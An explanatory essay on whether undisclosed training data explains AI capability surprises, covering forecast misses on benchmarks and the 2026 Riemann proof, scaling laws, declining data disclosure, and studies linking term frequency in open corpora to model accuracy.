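# How much capability surprise is explained by undisclosed training data

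## What a capability surprise is and what outsiders know about training data

A capability surprise is the gap between what an AI model does and what a stated forecast, or a trend fitted to earlier results, predicted it could do. A large one came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI developer Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several proof checkers.

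Few outsiders had expected the announcement. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. But many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, so the real expectation was probably earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

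Outsiders could not run the model, and they do not know what Anthropic trained it on. The training data may have included an amount or kind of mathematical material that would have made the proof look likely to anyone who knew of it. If it did not, the forecasters would have been just as wrong with a full list of the data. In principle, we can measure how much of such a surprise the hidden data explains, but we first need to define some terms.

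### How a model learns, and from what

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set most of them in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The model learns things like French and algebra to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

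What a model learns can be hard to guess from its training text. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small copy of a GPT network on millions of Othello games, written as sequences of moves only. The network became a nearly perfect player. The researchers found activity inside it that matched the layout of the board, though they had never shown it the board. When they flipped a piece in that internal layout, the network changed its moves to match.

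After pretraining comes post-training, which shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers train the model on sample answers and on human judgments of which answer is better. They also use reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader, such as a programming exercise that comes with its own tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training strengthens whatever earned the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed the model's exam results mainly to pretraining. It found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after training on human feedback. Post-training has grown much larger since then, so "training data" has to cover tasks as well as text. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic, including RL environments, in the billions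 of dollars.

Forecasts of capability usually refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval asks for short programs in Python. A benchmark score conveniently settles a forecast, but training data can raise the score in ways that have little to do with general ability. One way is contamination, the presence of the benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included portions of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training set, and dropped the benchmark from its results. Another is task preparation, which means training on material that resembles the benchmark's tasks without containing its questions. GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, comes with practice problems separate from the test, and OpenAI deliberately included some of them in GPT-4's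 pretraining data.

### What a scaling law leaves out

The best-known tool for predicting a model before anyone has built it is the scaling law, a fitted curve that links a model's prediction error (its "loss") to the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss L falls as a power of each of three quantities: the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D, and the training compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For data the law reads

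L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

where D₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to the results. Doubling the tokens multiplies the loss by about 0.94, so long as the model is large enough to make use of them.

D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a billion tokens of football reports and a billion tokens of worked algebra go into the formula as the same number. The composition of the data is reflected in the fitted constants, which Kaplan and colleagues estimated from a single dataset, WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They also tested their models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, where the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell as the loss on WebText2 fell. These results give some reassurance about average error on general prose, but they are much less help in predicting whether a model trained on a different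 mixture will be able to do number theory.

The mixture of training data matters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared seven weightings of the same sources for DeepMind's Gopher model and found that they produced different losses on four test text collections. The team chose to put about half the weight on one large web collection and 30% on books.

Developers can ignore all this when they predict their own models' performance, because they can hold the training recipe fixed. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, using a curve with compute as the only input. It also predicted the pass rate on part of HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The small models in both fits shared GPT-4's training methodology. An outsider who fits a line through several companies' public models over several years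 can't hold the recipe fixed. If one company improves its data, its next model lands above the line, and from outside this looks the same as a better algorithm. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers have called "algorithmic progress", the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, may be progress in data. Published estimates of that fall range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, so a large contribution from data could go unnoticed.

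### From an itemised list to a single phrase

Outsiders once had more information about training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, included a table of every source in the model's pretraining mix: filtered pages from the web archive Common Crawl (60%), WebText2 (22%), two book collections called Books1 and Books2 (8% each) and English Wikipedia (3%). These figures total 101% because of rounding. The table also gave the number of tokens in each source and how many times training passed over it. Readers could work out that GPT-3 was trained on all of Wikipedia about three times and on less than half of the Common Crawl data.

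Even with that list, outsiders knew only the names and token counts for about a sixth of the mix, because OpenAI never released Books1 and Books2, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. But developers kept itemising their training data for a while. Gopher's developers published the weights of their data mix in 2021, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) has a table much like GPT-3's, including the weight on abstracts from the medical database PubMed.

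OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 has no such table. It describes the pretraining data as publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other companies. It gives no details of "dataset construction", citing competition and safety. The only specific facts about the data in the main text are the remark about GSM-8K and a few others on contamination.

Since then, outsiders have had to infer much of what they could once read in a table. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) did this using tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, because a tokenizer's vocabulary carries traces of the text it was built from. GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, share a tokenizer, and the paper estimated that 62.6% of the text used to build it was code. The text used to train either model may have had a different share of code.

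### Three claims that need separating

Undisclosed training data explains a capability surprise only if three claims are true. First, without the data, the model would have lacked the ability or had less of it. Second, forecasters could not have known about the data when they made their forecasts. Third, if they had known, their forecasts would have been more accurate. It is easy to find cases where one or two of these claims are true and the rest are false or unsettled.

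Scientific American also reports a March 2023 demonstration in which the philosopher Raphaël Millière showed that a GPT model could execute computer code. He typed in a program to calculate the 83rd Fibonacci number, and the model returned the right answer, although it got the number wrong when he asked for it directly. Researchers had not been much surprised that GPT models could write code, since the internet is full of code to imitate. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and code in that data very likely contributed to the ability to execute programs. But everyone already assumed that the data contained a lot of code, and from that assumption they had predicted that the models would write programs, not that they would run them. Disclosing the percentage of code in the data would hardly have changed their expectations.

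GPT-3 is a different kind of case. Researchers were startled that it could use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition, and could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported this ability and listed the sources of the training data, but an entry such as "Common Crawl, 60%" doesn't indicate that a model will have it.

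GPT-4's score on GSM-8K, 92.0% against 57.1% for GPT-3.5, comes closer to meeting all three conditions. The practice problems in the pretraining mix plausibly caused part of the rise, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about them until its report appeared. A forecaster who had known would surely have guessed higher. OpenAI published no result for a GPT-4 trained without these problems, so their share of the 35-point rise is unknown. Step-by-step prompting may also have contributed, since OpenAI used it for GPT-4 but does not report using it for GPT-3.5.

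For the Riemann proof, only the claim about disclosure is secure. Nobody outside can test what the model's data contributed, and Alpöge's own part makes the causal claim even harder to assess. By his account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. There is also reason to doubt that a list of the training data would have moved the forecasts very far. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described Claude's significant progress on a related problem. In September OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released some 700 further results at once. These results were all public and were stronger evidence of ability than a list of data would have been, yet the Metaculus estimate still stood at 2035.

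*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from mathematicians that drew on more than 600 survey replies, asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It does not ask for the training data, so a company could comply in full and it would still be just as hard to test whether undisclosed data explains a capability surprise.

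### The share explained

The third claim comes in degrees, and a simple ratio expresses them:

share explained = 1 − (forecast error with the data / forecast error without the data)

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that a new model will score 60% on a benchmark, and it scores 80%, an error of 20 points. A second forecaster of the same skill, who has seen a description of the training data, predicts 65%, an error of 15 points. The share of the error explained by the description is 1 − 15/20, or one quarter. A share of 1 would mean that the description eliminates the error, and a share of 0 that it makes no difference. The share is negative if the description misleads the forecaster into a worse prediction.

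When a forecast is a probability, the share of the error explained by undisclosed data depends on how one scores the error. Superforecasters gave 10% to an event that happened. If knowing the data would have raised their forecast to 30% (again an invented figure), their distance from certainty would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, and the share explained would be 22%. Under the commonly used Brier score, which squares the distance, it would be 40%. Anyone who quotes a share should therefore also state the measure.

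The share also depends on who is forecasting. The night before the news of the Riemann proof, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether it was still several years away. His reply, as he recalls it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was not to be sure of such things anymore. Knowing the training data could remove less error from the forecast of someone who thinks this way than from the median Metaculus user's. Forecasters differ on other AI questions too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI, the rest being each expert's own uncertainty. A share computed for one panel may therefore not hold for another.

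The level of detail in a description of the training data also matters. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about arithmetic from "web pages, 60%". Knowing that the data included "part of the GSM-8K practice set" helps predict the score on that benchmark, but little else. Token counts, the share of code or mathematics, and the frequency of a particular kind of problem fall between these two levels of detail. The share of a capability surprise explained by undisclosed data may therefore be near zero for a coarse description of a training set and large for a detailed description of the same one.

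OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training had finished, with full knowledge of what was going into the model. But outsiders learned about the GSM-8K practice problems from the same document that reported the score, too late to use that information in a forecast. Disclosure at release can improve predictions about the next model if the developer has not changed how it trains its models.

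## Measuring how surprised forecasters were

People often say that nobody expected a result. To measure how unexpected it was, we need a forecast that somebody wrote down beforehand, with a date, a central estimate and an interval, such as the range that the forecaster thought had a 90% chance of containing the outcome. We can then express the miss in two units. In points, it is the outcome minus the central estimate. In interval widths, it is

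miss in widths = (outcome − central estimate) / (upper bound − lower bound)

The second unit, the width of the forecaster's interval, accounts for their confidence. A 10-point miss is a quarter of a width for someone whose interval spans 40 points, and two widths for someone whose interval spans 5. If the interval is symmetric, any outcome more than half a width from the centre lies outside it.

### The 2021 forecasts of MATH and MMLU

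In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict the best score that any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Two of them were MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimates were 57.1% for MMLU and 12.7% for MATH. The results were 67.5% and 50.3%, so the estimates were too low by 10.4 and 37.6 points.

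The MATH result missed the forecast by at least 2.9 interval widths. The forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI. The record was already 6.9% and couldn't fall, so the bottom of their interval was at least 6.9% and the interval was at most about 13 points wide. The MMLU result also fell outside its 90% interval, so that miss was more than half a width if the interval was roughly symmetric.

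The contest's software limited how wide an interval people could enter, which may have exaggerated the MMLU surprise but does not explain the MATH one. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, predicted the 2026 MATH score using software without this limit. The score models reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

A third way to express the miss is in time. The contest's forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, so the result came roughly three years early. But the model's developers published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had published it a day later, the recorded surprise would have been much smaller.

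Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The new MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was much of a surprise. OpenAI released GPT-4 that year without listing its training data, so at least one forecaster improved on two questions while disclosure got worse. But superforecasters in a late 2022 tournament still underestimated progress on benchmarks.

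### Forecasts for 2025, including some that were too high

Forecasters did better in a survey by AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
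| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |

Forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggested two causes, neither of which involves training data. Some people had not extended the benchmark's existing trend, and many thought developers would be reluctant to report a high score on a hacking test.

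The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Some forecasters had argued that scores would rise quickly because many developers optimise their models for this benchmark, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about the optimisation. Knowing that a developer is training for a benchmark can therefore make a forecast worse if the forecaster doesn't also know how much the training helps. The share of surprise explained would then be negative.

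The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted even faster progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted for 2025. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

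### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts he made in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, 62 points above his forecast. He had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and models reached 53% a year before his deadline.

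The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while most of the panel expected the score to be lower than that even a year later. Both groups were outsiders with little information about training data, so the difference between their forecasts must have come from something else, such as how they extended past trends.

Todd's explanation of his own errors supports this. He had assumed progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equally hard. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

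The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd says that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Those leaders know what is in their training data, but they also see unreleased models and set the budgets, so their better record is weak evidence that knowing the data improves forecasts.

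### Trends as a substitute for forecasts

Where nobody recorded a forecast, we can extend an earlier trend and measure how far the actual results differ from it. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in METR's first dataset. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

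A trend with doubling time d predicts

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Someone who extended the seven-month doubling trend by 20 months would have predicted about 7 hours for November 2026. METR found up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long. Nobody could have fitted the 3.6-month trend to the results available in March 2025, so its prediction of 47 hours, which would make the outcome look disappointing, doesn't count as a forecast. The comparison with the seven-month trend is rough, because METR measured the 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

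Forecasters can also start from a trend and give an interval. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was far too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. Her new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if it was still measurable.

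METR's figure of 27 hours is only 3 hours above her original estimate, or 0.12 interval widths. If METR's figure had been 100 hours, the miss would have been 76 hours, or three widths. Measured in doublings, which suit a quantity that grows exponentially, that miss would have been about one and a half widths. Her interval also covers only the middle 60% of her expectations. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve, her 90% interval would be about twice as wide, and the miss would be about half as many widths. Misses in interval widths are comparable only when the intervals have the same coverage and scale.

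The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the same multiple of the horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden run of doublings in the short range may therefore reflect little new ability.

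There is also disagreement about how far the trend applies outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with the lengths of tasks that models complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A model that exceeds forecasts on benchmarks can therefore still fall far short of them in real work.

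### How the choice of score can create a surprise

Some surprises come from the way researchers score a test. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then accuracy rose sharply.

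Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 5 to 3 to 1, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Looking only at fully correct answers could make this steady improvement seem sudden.

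"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of as right or wrong. The paper also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some tasks improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance.

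The jumps still matter despite this reply, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. But the reply does give forecasters a better method, which is to predict the smooth measure and then convert it into the score they care about. Some of the remaining differences between models may come from training, and emergence also fades once all models are prepared for the task in the same way.

Even without all-or-nothing marking, percentages can mislead people who extend them in a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of model m on benchmark b as

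score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's general capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b determines how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With α_b = 1, a model that starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty and gains one unit at a time would score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Its capability grows at a constant rate, but someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would forecast 8% instead of 12% for the third, and their forecasts would fall further below the actual scores at each of the next few steps. Todd made this mistake with FrontierMath.

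### Is the surprise general or confined?

Once we have measured a surprise and allowed for the scoring, we can use the formula above to separate a general gain in capability from a gain specific to one benchmark. In an invented example, the trend in capability implies that the next model will score 50% on a benchmark. The model's results on other benchmarks show that its general capability is above the trend, which implies a score of 65%. It actually scores 85%. Of the 35-point surprise, 15 points are general and 20 are specific to the benchmark.

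Most of the variation between models is in general capability. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured how closely each pair of rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 model.

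Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in the scores with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to every leading benchmark, so a model that scores high on it tends to be strong at everything. The second accounted for barely more variance than one would expect from random data. Models scored higher on it if they were good at using computers and completing long tasks, and lower if they were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

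Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their general capability, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

Surprise confined to one field is stronger evidence that data was the cause than surprise across many fields. More training compute tends to improve a model at many tasks at once, and forecasters have badly underestimated spending on it. In a 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. An error like that would make progress in every field look surprising. But a large collection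 of programming exercises should help mostly with programming, so if only one developer has it, that developer's models should be unusually good at it.

By this test, the 2021 contest gives some reason to suspect undisclosed training data. The forecasters missed by 37.6 points on MATH but by only 2.3 on video recognition, and they overestimated performance by 3.8 points on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images. But after the forecasts, researchers found better ways to prompt models on mathematics, such as having them write out their reasoning and take a vote among several answers. Either undisclosed data or better prompting would produce a surprise in mathematics alone.

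OpenAI and Anthropic each solved a Millennium problem in 2026, which makes a secret dataset at one company a less likely explanation for that year's mathematical results. The companies may have collected similar data, or they may share a training method that suits mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but noted that the speed-up may not extend beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, so a surprise in mathematics and programming could come from the method, from the tasks that developers train on, or from both.

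Surprise across many benchmarks doesn't rule out training data as the explanation either. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, and developers improve them all by paying for data on each one. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be to check whether models' scores on an unusual skill follow their general capability, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills were unusual in the training data.

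## Counting how often an ability's material occurs in open training data

Anyone can search the training data of some models. The research group EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text. The BigScience project trained its BLOOM models on a public corpus called ROOTS. Researchers can count how often the material for an ability occurs in such a corpus, then check whether the model does better where the count is higher. If it does, a forecaster who knew the counts in a closed model's data could have predicted part of what that model would do.

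The researcher starts with an ability that divides into many items, such as multiplication problems or trivia questions. The hardest decision is whether to count numbers, pairs of names, documents or pictures as occurrences of an item. The researcher then counts the occurrences, groups the items by count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and plots the model's average accuracy in each group against the logarithm of the count. Each model size needs its own line because larger models generally do better. The researcher also has to check whether rare items are harder than common ones for other reasons.

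### Numbers, facts and pictures

The simplest thing to count is a string of characters. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile. They then asked GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. They summarised the pattern with a simple difference:

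performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on common numbers than on rarer ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often.

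The researchers did not claim that frequency caused the gap. Small and round numbers are common in text, and they are also easier to multiply. The gap also doesn't mean much when a model is nearly perfect. GPT-J scored 99.6% after eight examples on converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero. The gap on this task was zero, but GPT-J made hardly any errors that frequency could have explained.

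A fact can be worded in many ways, so its occurrences are harder to count. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, treated a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with an entity linker, a program that identifies the person, place or thing a phrase refers to. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The other 40% contained nothing relevant, so the counts are rough.

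The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, predicts accuracy less well than the number that mention both. Single-name counts also rise with accuracy, but only because famous names tend to appear together. Among questions where the two names shared fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer predicted whether the model knew the answer.

For image-text models, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five public collections of captioned images. The count included only pairs in which the concept appeared in both the caption and the image, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the two had no concept in common. Across 34 models, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count.

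### What a log-linear relation means

Kandpal and colleagues found much the same shape for facts. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the corpus had ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it had 10,000. A line through those two points is

accuracy ≈ 15% + 10 points × log₁₀(number of relevant documents)

Each additional 10 percentage points requires ten times as many documents. Going from 25% to 35% takes 90 more documents, and going from 45% to 55% takes 9,000 more. Doubling the number of documents adds 3 points from any starting point.

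The logarithm limits the size of the surprise that hidden data of this kind can explain. On this line, a 30-point surprise means the developer had a thousand times as many relevant documents as the forecaster assumed. That is quite possible for an obscure subject, since one purchased archive could raise the count from 10 to 10,000, but it is implausible for a subject that already fills a million web pages.

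The line applies to one model and one set of questions. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. A forecaster therefore needs to know a model's size as well as the document counts.

### Whether common items are just easier

If questions about rare facts are harder, accuracy would rise with the number of relevant documents even if that number had no effect. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to another set of questions, Natural Questions. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows that the rare questions were no harder to answer from a text. It doesn't show that the facts were as easy to remember. When given the right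 paragraph, GPT-Neo models also did better on the rarer questions, so their trouble with rare facts came from not knowing them. The researchers also retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, which is a more direct test of cause.

Another possible confound is that a collection with many pictures of a concept is also more likely to contain pictures that closely resemble the test images. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million image-text pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and examined a model trained on the rest. The model was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the concept's count in the training data.

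The best way to control for difficulty is to compare tasks that require the same work. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 2 is no harder to decode than a shift of 3. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, because 1 is the obvious first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and message boards use 13. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding all 25 shifts. GPT-4 got 82% of sentences right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

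GPT-4 showed the same pattern in sorting. It put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 32% of the time. The researchers estimated that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse order in C4, a public corpus of web pages. Ascending and descending number order are about equally common in C4, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. If sorting backwards were hard in itself, GPT-4 should have done worse on descending numbers too.

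These counts measure how often a task occurs, but accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is, even when the task has only one correct answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A prediction based only on how often a task occurs will therefore overestimate how well a model does it on unusual content.

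### How reasoning training weakened the relation

A year later the same group tested o1-preview, an early version of a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%. The new model scored 100% and 99.9%.

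A forecast based on counts would have been off by nearly 100 points on second-letter acronyms. These acronyms are unlikely to have suddenly become common on the web. Much of the gain may come from o1's ability to write out intermediate steps, which GPT-4 had not been told to do. But OpenAI has not published o1's training tasks, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it was trained on similar puzzles.

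Frequency still mattered when the tasks were hard enough to cause errors. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was much more accurate at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right. Counts may therefore predict how many tokens a reasoning model needs for a task even when they no longer predict its accuracy.

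### Counts from a substitute corpus

GPT-4's training data is secret, so McCoy and colleagues used counts from the open datasets C4 and the Pile instead. This substitution works fairly well. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in each of five public corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 (1 means the same order). Because GPT-3's data is not public either, they estimated its counts by scaling up those from OpenWebText, an open corpus of web pages linked on Reddit. GPT-3's accuracy rose with these estimated counts too.

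Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts also correlate between image collections, at 0.63 to 0.97. They built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models, including ones that OpenAI and Google had trained on private collections, did up to 20 points worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard image test. The difference was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

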